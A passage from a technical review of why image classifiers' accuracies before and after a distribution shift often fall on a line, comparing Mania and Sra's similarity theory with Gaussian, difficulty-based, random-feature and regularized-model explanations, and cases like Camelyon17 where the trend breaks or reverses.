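Mania and Sra say that they left out a model because it breaks the condition under test. Not disclosing this would have been a serious fault, and the omission does make the wedge look tidier than it is. Baek and colleagues' probit line predicts the omitted model's accuracy on the new images to within half a point, so the model stays near the line although some of its outcomes violate closeness. Mania and Sra list as an open question whether collinear models ever violate their conditions in practice, and the omitted model seems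 to be a mild example of such a violation.

The proof still works if closeness fails for some triples of models. To show that models 2 and 3 lie near the line from model 1 to model 4, it needs closeness only for the triples 1, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 4. Likewise, showing that all 66 models lie near the line from the weakest to the strongest requires closeness for only 64 of the 45,760 triples.

The results for CIFAR-10 are less favourable. Mania and Sra compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1 on 30 models, which have 24,360 mixed outcomes. Dominance probabilities were all below 0.08 and mostly 0.04 or less, so the models are similar enough. However, the wedge requires δ2 = 1.7, with δ1 = 0, ν1 = 0.005 and ν2 = 0.02. For ordered models with accuracies of 85%, 90% and 95%, the bound is then almost nine points, which is too weak to be of much use when neighbouring models are only five points apart.

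The large value comes from rare outcomes, with probabilities of at most 3% on CIFAR-10. If these probabilities tripled, the absolute change would still be small. For the more common outcomes, δ2 = 0.8 and ν2 = 0.01 would be enough, with over 95% of outcomes inside the limits. Mania and Sra point out that their analysis also works with curved limits, which could allow large proportional changes for rare outcomes only.

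δ2 had to be well above zero because the CIFAR-10 line is steep. Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.69, so the images that separate models must have become about 1.7 times as common on average. Under the definition of closeness, this is a large shift. But the derivation for ordered models works whenever the growth factors are close to each other, even if they are far from one. If every factor were exactly 1.69, the points would lie exactly on a line. A definition that measured how much the factors vary, and ignored their average, would match the proof better. It still would not give a useful guarantee for CIFAR-10, because the measured factors there vary widely.

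Miller and colleagues note that Mania and Sra checked their conditions only on rebuilt versions of existing test sets, which are the mildest natural shifts. It would be useful to know whether closeness also holds for a larger shift with a good line, such as the one in the satellite images, and which condition fails for Gaussian noise, which has no good line. Miller and colleagues leave open whether the conditions can be used to distinguish such shifts or to predict which scale will make a trend straightest.

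Other theory reaches similar conclusions without comparing models example by example. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) studies families of models that differ in how strongly their training penalizes complexity. In large systems, each model's errors on the two distributions depend almost entirely on a single quantity, so one error determines the other. Unlike Mania and Sra's argument, this one requires mathematical assumptions about the data.

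### Why the probit scale fits so well

On the probit scale, the line through the 66 ImageNet models has residuals of at most about one point, far smaller than the theorem requires. Recht and colleagues explained why this scale works well with a model of the data and the classifiers in which the relation is exactly linear. Mania and Sra suggest that the good fit may instead be a lucky by-product of their limits.

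They calculated the lowest ImageNetV2 accuracy that the two conditions permit at each ImageNet accuracy. The resulting curve follows the probit fit only loosely with the wider wedge but closely with the narrower one. The real models would then lie about as far below a straight line as the narrower limits allow, and a curve along those limits happens to look like a probit curve.

A piecewise line should fit just as well in that case. Suppose one of the ordered models lies as far below the line between the weakest and the strongest as the limits allow. Ignoring the small allowances, the group of examples that separates it from the weakest model must have changed in size by the smallest permitted factor, 1 − δ1, and the group that separates it from the strongest by the largest, 1 + δ2. Any further model between the weakest and this one divides the first group in two. Neither part can change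 by a factor smaller than 1 − δ1, so both must change by exactly that factor, and the further model lies on the straight segment between the weakest model and this one. The same reasoning applies to models between this one and the strongest. All the models then lie on two straight segments, with the steeper one on the right.

The two-piece line that Mania and Sra fitted to the ImageNet models has this shape, and its R² is only 0.0004 below that of the probit fit. The two Fisher vector models in their collection illustrate the shallow part. They differ by 13.9 points on ImageNet and 9.1 points on ImageNetV2, which gives a slope of 0.65, compared with 1.11 for the line through the whole collection.

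The near tie does not show that the two-piece line is the better description, because that line has four adjustable numbers (two slopes, a height and the location of the bend) and the probit line has two. But other evidence also suggests that the probit scale is not special. Andreassen and colleagues compared three scales on nearly the same ImageNet models and on CIFAR-10 models, after adding several low-accuracy models.

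| Scale | R² on CIFAR-10 | R² on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Probit | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Logit | 0.998 | 0.996 |

The logit of an accuracy a, log(a/(1 − a)), stretches the two ends of the range much as the probit does, and it fits slightly better on both datasets. A good probit fit is therefore weak evidence for any theory that specifically predicts the probit scale. Mania and Sra expect two-piece trends to be more common than probit lines, but they had only a few shifts to judge from.

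### Three ways for a new model to be more robust

If the two conditions keep models near a line, they also indicate how a model could leave it. Mania and Sra describe three ways in which a new model can be more robust than earlier ones:

- It can move up the existing line. When the slope is above one, better models lose less accuracy. Such a model has no effective robustness.
- It can reveal that the distributions are not close. Outcomes in which the new model is right may become much more common under the shift than the wedge allows, although all the earlier models stayed within it. This might happen with a model trained on different data.
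- It can be unlike the earlier models. With high dominance probabilities, a model can lie well above or below the line even when the distributions are close.

CLIP appeared while they were revising the paper. They guessed that it is robust because it differs from earlier models, but left the question to others.

Andreassen and colleagues tested the guess by adding four models to the ImageNet collection. Two had high effective robustness. One was a zero-shot CLIP model, and the other was a large network pretrained on JFT and stopped at its most robust point during fine-tuning. The other two were the same models after they had finished training on ImageNet. The two robust models had higher dominance probabilities than any pair in the original collection, but closeness still seemed to hold. Mania and Sra's wedge contained 99.8% of all the mixed outcomes, and those involving the robust models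 were not unusual.

The overall percentage is not a very sensitive test. If the original collection contained all 67 models of Recht and colleagues, the two robust models appear in only about 8% of the triples. Even if every outcome outside the wedge involved a robust model, these exceptions would make up only about 2.4% of those triples' outcomes. But the Fisher vector model that Mania and Sra omitted puts about 0.2% of outcomes outside the wedge by itself, so it could account for nearly all the exceptions. Both points are compatible with Andreassen and colleagues' conclusion that robust models break the dominance condition but not the closeness condition.

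The theorem does not imply that a model must break one of the two conditions to be robust. Zero-shot CLIP loses about six points less on ImageNetV2 than ordinary models do. For models with accuracies between 60% and 80%, the two conditions together still allow a distance of 8.4 points or more from the line through two others, so CLIP could have been this robust while meeting both. CLIP's dominance probabilities are in fact unusually high, which supports Mania and Sra's guess, but this is an empirical finding that the theorem did not require.

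The converse also fails, because differing from other models allows a model to leave the line but doesn't force it to. The CLIP model with a final layer trained on ImageNet had almost no effective robustness, yet its dominance probabilities were higher than those of the standard models. They were also slightly higher on average than those of the fully fine-tuned JFT model, which kept about one point of effective robustness.

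Andreassen and colleagues interpret their results as showing that standard models behave as if they shared one scale of difficulty, on which better models classify the easy images correctly and also progressively harder ones. Robust models seem to have a different scale, perhaps because they learned from more varied data. Kaplun and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that pretrained models are also more consistent with one another. When they trained networks from scratch, many test images became harder as the networks improved, but with pretraining on ImageNet this almost never happened. For pretrained models, even accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rose with CIFAR-10 accuracy.

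If pretrained models are nearly ordered among themselves but not relative to models trained from scratch, the theorem would apply to each group separately. Each group could then have its own line, as the two groups do on the iWildCam animal photographs. Measuring dominance probabilities within and between the groups on iWildCam would test this directly, but none of these studies did so.

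## Explanations that start from the data

Mania and Sra's proof takes the overlap between models' mistakes as given and assumes almost nothing about the data. Other theories assume formulas for the data and the shift, and usually a very simple kind of model, and then derive how accuracy on the original data relates to accuracy on the shifted data. Real photographs don't follow such formulas, but each derivation shows which property of a shift makes this relationship linear and which changes would make it nonlinear.

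### Two Gaussian classes

Miller and colleagues consider a task with two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers. Within a class, x has a normal distribution with mean yμ, where μ is a fixed vector, and with variance σ² in every direction. The data therefore form two round clouds centred on μ and −μ. The shift replaces μ and σ with

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

The factor α moves the clouds closer together or further apart, and γ changes their width. The centres also move a distance β along Δ, a random vector of length one.

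The classifiers are linear. Each has a vector of weights θ and answers with the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx, so it is right when y·θᵀx is positive. That quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Therefore

ID accuracy = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖))

Putting μ′ and σ′ into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖

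The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every linear classifier. The last term is the classifier's distance from that line, and it depends on the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance is at most

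(β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

Four times as many dimensions halve this limit. To cover N classifiers at once, one replaces 2/δ with 2N/δ, which widens it only slightly.

Suppose α is 0.7 and γ is 1. A classifier with an ID accuracy of 84.1% has a probit value of 1, which the shift lowers to 0.7, an accuracy of 75.8%. For a classifier with an ID accuracy of 97.7%, the probit value falls from 2 to 1.4, an accuracy of 91.9%. Miller and colleagues simulated this case with 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5, σ of about 0.032 and a μ of length one. The random term then has a standard deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale, or about 1.6 percentage points for the weaker classifier. With 95% probability, the theorem limits the distance from the predicted line to 0.14 for a single classifier and to 0.20 for a hundred classifiers at once. The linear models in the simulation followed the line, and so did nearest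 neighbours and random forests, which are nonlinear methods that the theorem doesn't cover.

On the probit scale this line always passes through the origin, because a classifier that guesses between two balanced classes has 50% accuracy both before and after the shift. The fitted line from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 has an intercept of −0.309, which no choice of α and γ can reproduce. The Gaussian model therefore shows how a line can arise but doesn't describe the one ImageNet classifiers follow.

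### When the shift and the classifiers are related

The result depends on Δ being independent of θ. Any procedure that learns only from the original distribution meets this condition, whatever its loss function, regularization or number of training examples. The model is therefore consistent with the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which changing these choices moved networks along the line but not off it.

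An adversary who knows the classifier can break the independence. In a second simulation, Miller and colleagues replaced the random Δ with a vector only 0.03 long that pointed directly against one classifier's weights. This lowers the classifier's probit value by 0.47, about nine times the typical effect of a random Δ more than thirty times as long. If the classifier's ID accuracy is 84.1%, its OOD accuracy is 59% instead of 75.8%. Under real adversarial attacks, which make small changes to pixels to fool a given network, the accuracies of different networks also don't fall on a common line. Miller and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand such attacks that had 91% accuracy on clean images and about 65% under attack, while ordinary networks had between 0% and 10% under the same attack.

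ImageNet-A and CIFAR-10-Neg depend on classifiers less strongly, since classifiers were used only to choose the images. Even so, the theorem gives no reason to expect the usual line on either dataset.

Training data can also contain information about the shift. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution whose mean was near the shifted one. The classifiers became more accurate on the shifted data and less accurate on the original data. Classifiers trained with the same number of extra examples lay roughly on their own line, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The pattern on iWildCam looks similar, with separate lines for pretrained and newly trained models.

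If this account of pretraining is right, a pretrained network should leave the line only on shifts that its pretraining data are informative about. Miller and colleagues trained a new final layer on two CLIP networks. The networks lay above the line on CIFAR-10 but did not clearly deviate from it on the FMoW satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIP's web images include many more of the objects in CIFAR-10 than views of the ground from space. This explanation fits the theory, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody measured how informative the web images are about either shift.

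Relevant data may not be enough, either. Another of their CIFAR-10 models was trained on extra unlabelled images from Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 and its shifted test sets come from, and it stayed exactly on the line. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had filtered those images, and the filtering may have removed the variety that would have helped.

### Noise with the shape of the data

So far the clouds have been round. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a covariance matrix Σ takes the place of σ². Suppose the shift leaves the means alone and changes Σ to Σ′. The two probit values are then

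θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ) and θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣ′θ)

Their ratio is the same for every θ only if Σ′ is a multiple of Σ. Adding equal, independent noise to every coordinate (isotropic noise) meets this condition only if the clouds were already round.

Miller and colleagues simulated data with 490 coordinates of variance 0.5 and ten of variance 0.005. The noise added 0.125 to each variance. This multiplies the probit value of a classifier that uses only the high-variance coordinates by √(0.5/0.625), or 0.89. For a classifier that uses only the ten low-variance coordinates, the factor is √(0.005/0.13), or 0.20. If both have an ID accuracy of 84.1%, the noise lowers the first to 81.4% and the second to 57.8%. In this setting, ridge regularization, which penalizes the squared length of θ, makes a classifier more robust because it discourages large weights on the low-variance coordinates.

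This gave Miller and colleagues a prediction to test on real images. Gaussian noise was one of the shifts with the weakest linear trend on CIFAR-10, and the noise they usually used was isotropic. Natural images are far from isotropic, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. They therefore made a second noisy test set, with noise similar in magnitude to the first but with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and tested the same models on both.

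| Noise added to CIFAR-10 test images | R² | Remaining scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.44 | 75% |
| Same covariance as the images | 0.93 | 26% |

As before, the scatter is the square root of 1 − R². The improvement is large and in the direction the theory predicted before the test. Most explanations of collinearity don't have this kind of support. But this is one comparison on one dataset, and the two kinds of noise may also spread the models' OOD accuracies differently, which by itself would change R². Even with matched noise, R² is lower than the value of about 0.99 for several natural shifts.

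The theory also leaves much unexplained. Fog changes an image's pixels in a way largely unrelated to their natural covariance, yet CIFAR-10 models follow a precise line on foggy images. Image corruptions in general produce clearer lines for ImageNet models than for CIFAR-10 models, and Miller and colleagues do not know why.

### Difficulty and skill

Instead of describing the inputs, one can describe how hard they are. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, divided images into easy and hard ones and supposed that every model's error rate is κ times higher on the hard ones. The shift changes only the shares of the two kinds, from p₁ easy and p₂ hard to q₁ and q₂. A model's error rate on each test set is then a fixed multiple of its error rate on easy images, so

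new error = (q₁ + κq₂) / (p₁ + κp₂) × old error

This is a line on the plain accuracy scale that passes through 100% on both axes. (The last line of the published derivation drops a constant, which makes the accuracies look proportional instead of the errors.)

The measured errors are not proportional. In the same paper, AlexNet's error rate rose from 18.0% to 31.1%, a factor of 1.7, while the error rate of DARC, a better network, rose from 3.4% to 10.5%, a factor of 3.1. The ImageNet results are even further from proportional. If they were proportional with the fitted slope of 1.11, an error rate of 24% would become about 27%, but the fitted line gives 36%. Recht and colleagues offered the mixture only to illustrate how a line can arise.

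Their 2019 paper on ImageNet replaced the two kinds of image with a continuous scale. Each image has a difficulty τ, and each model j has a single number for its skill, s_j. The probability that the model is right on an image of difficulty τ is Φ(s_j − τ). Across a test set, difficulty has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s_j − m) / √(σ² + 1))

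Skill is the only thing that differs between models. Solving for it on the first test set and inserting it into the formula for the second gives an exact line on the probit scale, with

slope = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and intercept = (m₁ − m₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

A harder test set lowers the line, and more varied difficulty flattens it. Unlike the two Gaussian classes, this model can reproduce the fitted ImageNetV2 line. If σ₁ is 2.1, for example, the slope of 0.946 and intercept of −0.309 imply that σ₂ is about 2.25 and that the new images are 0.76 harder on average. A classifier that is right on 84% of images at one difficulty is right on 59% of images that are 0.76 harder.

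If models err independently on images of equal difficulty, the value 2.1 gives two models with 76% accuracy a similarity of about 0.85, which is the average that Mania and colleagues measured on ImageNet. A single scale of difficulty can therefore produce both the line and the average overlap in mistakes, but not the differences in overlap between equally accurate pairs.

The normal distributions are needed only to explain why the line relating the models' accuracies is straight. A model with more skill is more likely to be right at every difficulty, so it has higher accuracy on any mixture of images. The assumption that all models share one difficulty scale therefore already implies that their ranking stays the same. That assumption is false for the images in CIFAR-10-Neg, on which better networks do worse. Recht and colleagues stress that their model should not be taken as the true explanation,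 and Miller and colleagues object that it is unclear which property of an image determines its difficulty. Unless that property is identified, the only way to measure a test set's difficulty is to run models on it and check their answers.

### Random features and squared error

In *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington study covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the rule that connects inputs to labels does not. They use models that predict a number instead of a class, and they measure squared error.

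Ordinary linear regression shows the idea. Let λᵢ be the variance of the training inputs in the i-th of their principal directions (the directions in which they vary independently of one another), and let rᵢ be the variance of the shifted inputs in that same direction. If there are more training examples than inputs, then

expected OOD error = average of rᵢ/λᵢ × expected ID error

As the training set grows, the ID and OOD errors both fall, and plotting one against the other gives a straight line. Suppose half the directions have a training variance of 1.5 and the other half 0.5. If a shift swaps the two values, the ratio of shifted variance to training variance averages 1.67, and the OOD error is always 1.67 times the ID error. If a shift changes 1.5 to 1.8 and 0.5 to 0.2, the ratio averages 0.8. Regression learns a weight poorly when its input hardly varies in training, so a shift does damage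 by making the model rely on such inputs.

Tripuraneni and colleagues prove their main result for random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. They assume that the inputs are normally distributed and that the numbers of input dimensions, hidden units and training examples all grow without limit in fixed proportions. Without regularization and with more hidden units than training examples, the OOD error is an exact linear function of the ID error as the number of hidden units changes.

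They also connect the slope to the kind of shift. For shifts that leave the total variance unchanged, they call a shift hard if rᵢ/λᵢ falls steadily as λᵢ rises, and easy if that ratio rises steadily. The slope is at least one for hard shifts and at most one for easy shifts, but many shifts are neither.

For comparison, Tripuraneni and colleagues plot existing ImageNet results. The slope is 1.37 for a greyscale version of ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for the version made from the photographs that workers ticked most often. The slopes are in the predicted order, but they resemble the prediction only loosely, because the plots show classification accuracy instead of squared error, and because they call the first set hard and the second easy based on how the sets were made, without comparing variances.

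The line in the theorem also covers fewer kinds of models than the lines in the experiments, because it connects models that differ only in width. When the models have fewer hidden units than training examples, the relation is markedly curved, and the slope generally depends on the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, networks trained on 1% of the images lie on the same line as networks trained on all of them.

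### Regularized models that keep their order

Daniel LeJeune, Jiayu Liu and Reinhard Heckel allow more to vary in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*. They study linear models with ridge regularization, and the shift is again a change in the covariance of normally distributed inputs. The loss can be any of a large class of convex functions, and the models can differ in their amount of regularization, number of examples and label noise.

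The proof works because, in large systems, training reduces to two numbers. Let β* be the weights of the true rule. As the number of inputs and examples grows in proportion, the trained weights behave like

aβ* + cg

where g is pure random noise. Everything that the experimenter can vary affects only a and c. The error rate R of a linear classifier depends only on its angle to the true rule, so if the training inputs vary equally in all directions,

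tan(π · ID error) = c/a

The shift stretches the inputs by different amounts in different directions. Let γ now be the average variance of the shifted inputs in the directions that matter for the true rule, and κ their average variance in all the directions that the training inputs covered. The shift multiplies the useful part of the prediction by √γ and the noise by √κ, so

tan(π · OOD error) = √(κ/γ) × tan(π · ID error)

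If κ/γ is 5, an error rate of 10% becomes 20%, and 20% becomes 32.4%. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a line with slope one.

The shifted inputs may also vary in directions that the training inputs never covered. In one of the paper's simulations, an eighth of the shifted directions are new. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes on the original distribution is then wrong on 11.5% of the shifted examples. The log-tan relation is no longer linear, but the classifiers keep the same order.

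LeJeune, Liu and Heckel point out that the log-tan scale is very close to a probit scale, and suggest that rebuilt test sets such as ImageNetV2 may contain no new directions. However, the log-tan scale resembles the probit of twice the error rate, because a two-class error rate runs only from 0 to 50%. The slope on the log-tan scale is also always exactly one. The good probit fit on ImageNet therefore supports the suggestion only weakly.

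The choice of metric matters more in this theory than in the others. For squared error, a fixed relation exists only if γ equals κ, and it is then a straight line. The order of classifiers by logistic or hinge loss, two common training losses, can change even when their order by error rate does not. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel therefore advise comparing classifiers by error rate. The type of regularization matters too. When the penalty is on the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, their proof that the order is preserved covers only the case where γ equals κ.

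All of this holds for a single set of input features, whereas a deep network learns its own. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel trained seven networks to tell even from odd digits in MNIST and tested them throughout training on ARDIS, a harder set of handwritten digits. Each network followed its own curve, and their formula fitted all but ResNet-50 well, though the test was lenient because they chose two parameters separately for each network. If networks with different features can lie on different curves, as they did here, the theory does not explain why quite different architectures share one line on CIFAR-10.

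### Comparison with the explanation from similarity

The table compares these theories with Mania and Sra's. The last column lists what one could check with labelled data from the original distribution but only unlabelled data from the new one.

| Theory | Models | Shift | Result | Can be checked without OOD labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian classes | linear classifiers | rescaled means and noise, random direction | near a probit line | whether the covariance keeps its shape |
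| Difficulty and skill | one skill number each | mean and spread of difficulty | exact probit line | nothing about the new difficulties |
| Random features | wide networks with a random hidden layer | input covariance | exact line in squared error | whether the shift is hard or easy |
| Regularized linear models | ridge-regularized | input covariance | same order by error rate, sometimes a line | κ and γ, but not the effect of new directions |
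| Similar mistakes | any with low dominance probabilities | limited change in mixed outcomes | near a line | dominance, but not closeness |

Theories about covariance have an advantage here, because covariance can be measured from unlabelled inputs. But both theories of covariate shift also assume that the labelling rule stays the same, and checking that requires labels. Even if the rule is unchanged, the training data contain no information about how labels depend on directions in which the training inputs do not vary. For deep networks, it is also unclear whether to measure the covariance of the pixels or of the features that each network computes from them.

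Miller and colleagues acknowledge that neither their theory nor those of Recht and colleagues can predict which real shifts will produce a line. They see an advantage in starting from a concrete distribution, because they can change it to see when the line disappears. Mania and Sra instead value the generality of their approach, which does not assume any particular distribution.

The theories disagree about whether collinear models have to make similar mistakes. In the Gaussian model, they don't have to. For example, three linear classifiers with ID accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90% make independent mistakes if their weights are at right angles to one another, which is easy to arrange in 100,000 dimensions. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, and leaving out the small random term, their OOD accuracies are 72.2%, 76.6% and 81.5%. Even on the plain accuracy scale, the middle classifier is within 0.3 points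 of the line through the other two.

These classifiers violate both of Mania and Sra's conditions at the levels measured for ImageNet. The two weaker ones have a dominance probability of 0.12, higher than any pair of ImageNet models in Mania and Sra's collection. The probability that only the weakest of the three is right rises from 1.2% to 3.1%, above the 2.5% maximum allowed by the wider ImageNet wedge. So in principle, similar mistakes can produce collinearity but aren't necessary for it.

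The theories also differ on which new models should leave the line. If models stay on it because they make similar mistakes, those with unusual mistakes are the most likely to leave, whatever their training data. In the Gaussian model, unusual mistakes make no difference, and a classifier leaves the line only if its weights contain information about the shift. Zero-shot CLIP makes unusual mistakes and also learned from data that may contain information about the shift, so its robustness fits both theories. A better test would be to train classifiers only on the original distribution but force them to rely on different parts of the input, so that their mistakes overlap as little as possible. If they stayed on the line, overlapping mistakes could not be the reason.

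## Shifts where the ranking changes

On some real shifts, ID accuracy hardly predicts OOD accuracy. One such shift is in Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Miller and colleagues trained models to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour cells, using about 302,000 patches from three hospitals. They tested the models on other patches from these hospitals and on about 85,000 patches from another hospital, which stains and scans its tissue differently. Half the patches in each test set contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies from about 50% to about 95%.

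### What reduces the scatter on Camelyon17

Two training runs of the same network can behave differently on new data because they start from different random weights, so Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged its accuracies. They also tried pretraining on ImageNet, and colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of the training images to imitate differences between hospitals.

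| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With colour jitter | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging ten runs did not change R² for the models trained from scratch. If their scatter had come only from independent differences between runs, averaging would have cut its variance to a tenth and raised R² to about 0.87, so most of it must come from lasting differences between the models. With colour jitter, the same calculation gives 0.97, close to the measured 0.95, so most of the scatter that remained with jitter came from independent differences between runs.

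Colour jitter also raised average OOD accuracy considerably, which suggests that the models had been relying on colour, some much more than others. However, all the models trained this way have fairly high ID accuracy, and Miller and colleagues caution that weaker models might not follow the same trend. Pretraining weakened the relation here, although on the iWildCam animal photographs the relation was stronger for pretrained models.

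The correlation also depends on when training stops. When Miller and colleagues stopped each run at its best accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals, R² for the averaged models rose from 0.39 to 0.77. When they chose the stopping point using a separate set of shifted images, R² was only 0.46, and they did not establish why the two methods differed.

Part of the scatter may be due to the test set. Its 85,000 OOD patches come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide look alike, so it contains much less information than 85,000 unrelated patches would. Miller and colleagues simulated this with photographs of aeroplanes and cats from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They kept a few images per class and added altered copies until each test set had 10,000 images. With one or two distinct images per class the linear fit was very poor, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of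 distinct images grew. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit much less, and R² was still 0.89 with two distinct training images per class.

### A cue that stops working

An invented example shows how reliance on colour can change the ranking. Suppose the shape of the cells gives the right answer on 80% of patches in every hospital. The colour of the stain gives the right answer on 90% of patches in the training hospitals but on only 10% in the new one. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data and misleads elsewhere, is called a spurious feature. If a model goes by colour on a random share w of the patches and by shape on the rest, then

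ID accuracy = 0.8 + 0.1w

OOD accuracy = 0.8 − 0.7w

A model that ignores colour gets 80% accuracy both before and after the shift. One that uses colour half the time gets 85% before and 45% after, and one that uses only colour gets 90% before and 10% after. Relying more on colour therefore raises accuracy before the shift but lowers it afterwards. If accuracy after the shift is plotted against accuracy before it, the points lie exactly on a line with a slope of −7.

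The cue can do harm even if it doesn't reverse. The table varies how often colour predicts correctly in the new hospital and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Colour right after the shift | OOD accuracy, w = 0 (ID 80%) | OOD accuracy, w = 0.5 (ID 85%) | OOD accuracy, w = 1 (ID 90%) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 82.5% | 85% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 70% | 80% | 75% | 70% | −1 |
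| 10% | 80% | 45% | 10% | −7 |

The trend disappears when colour is exactly as reliable as shape. It turns negative when colour is less reliable, so the ranking can reverse even if colour is still right 70% of the time.

Models also differ in how well they read shapes. Let c be a model's accuracy when it goes by shape. If colour is right 90% of the time before the shift and 10% after it, then for every c

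OOD accuracy = ID accuracy − 0.8w

Models with the same w but different c lie on a rising line with slope one. Models with different w lie on a vertical line if they have the same ID accuracy, and on the falling line described above if they have the same c. One shift can produce all three patterns, depending on the models tested.

The pure shape model and the pure colour model would look ordinary before the shift. If their errors are independent, their dominance probability is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is within the range that Mania and Sra measured on ImageNet. After the shift, the share of patches that only the shape model classifies correctly rises from 8% to 72%. Mania and Sra's closeness condition rules out such a change, but the change cannot be predicted from the original data alone.

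### Falling trends in real datasets

Inverse trends are easy to construct, but researchers disagree about whether they occur in practice. In a large 2022 study, Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image models on many datasets and found rising, vertical and flat lines as well as shapeless clouds, but no falling lines. Teney, Lin and colleagues argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) that inverse trends do occur and that earlier studies missed them because of their choice of models.

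Their main experiment uses Camelyon17. They took ten copies of one network, which the makers of the dataset had trained from different random seeds, and retrained only the final layer of each. Some of these final layers had ordinary training for one to ten epochs. For the others, Teney and colleagues trained 24 at a time and added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + 10 × (sum, over all pairs, of the overlap between their gradients)

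The gradient here is the direction in which a small change in the network's features most increases the classifier's top score, so it indicates which features the classifier depends on. The overlap is the dot product of two such gradients. The penalty makes the 24 classifiers depend on different features while they all learn the same task.

With ordinary training, additional epochs tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and lower OOD accuracy. The effect is small, and the close-up plots, which use validation images from outside the training hospitals, cover only about two points on each axis. The classifiers trained to differ cover a much wider range, over which OOD accuracy first rises with ID accuracy, then peaks and clearly falls.

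Teney and colleagues then plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs, and the falling trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, like one of the patterns that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The networks had nearly the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracies, which hid the smaller trend within each network.

Some studies restrict the choice even further by keeping only the models with the best ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues describe a benchmark whose makers tuned every method for ID accuracy. All the methods reached 98% to 99%, and the makers reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. A correlation would have been hard to detect in so narrow a range. In the invented example, this is like holding ID accuracy fixed and varying only w.

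The objection is sound, but it also applies to the diverse classifiers. The penalty produces models few people would train for ordinary use, and Miller and colleagues' conjecture about ImageNet concerns only models from ordinary training. For ordinarily trained models, the differences between random seeds are a bigger problem on Camelyon17 than the trade-off during training. In the plots, OOD accuracy ranges from about 45% to 70% for some networks and from about 65% to 90% for another.

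Forcing classifiers to rely on different features is close to the test that would distinguish Mania and Sra's theory from that of Miller and colleagues. Results on Camelyon17 cannot distinguish them, because the accuracies of ordinary models do not follow a line there. The same experiment on CIFAR-10.2 or the FMoW satellite images would be more informative.

Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets, this time without the penalty. They compared ordinary training with common alternatives, such as balancing the classes, and recorded the results at every epoch.

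| Task | Shift | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Subject category of a scientific abstract | different period | clear trade-off |
| Type of bird (Waterbirds) | backgrounds swapped between the types | inverse |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | worst group instead of average | trade-off, minimal if only the final layer is trained |
| Male or female in yearbook portraits | different period | mostly rising, slight trade-off at the top |
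| Hospital readmission | different period | mostly rising |

They count the first four as cases of inverse correlation, but these are not equally strong evidence. Waterbirds is synthetic, and its makers built the reversal into it. The CivilComments comparison plots worst-group accuracy against average accuracy, so it changes the measure as well as the data. The scientific abstracts are the strongest evidence of the four because nobody designed that shift to mislead a classifier. The trade-off plausibly arises because the popularity of research subjects changes, so a model that has learned which subjects were common in one period is more accurate in that period and less accurate in another.

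### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) found that these errors, combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the right answer, can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated.

To fit an example with a wrong label, a model has to distinguish it from similar examples with correct labels. It can do this by putting small weights on many irrelevant features. The effects of these weights add up on the mislabelled example but mostly cancel on a new example from the same distribution, so ID accuracy suffers little. If the irrelevant features shift, the effects may no longer cancel.

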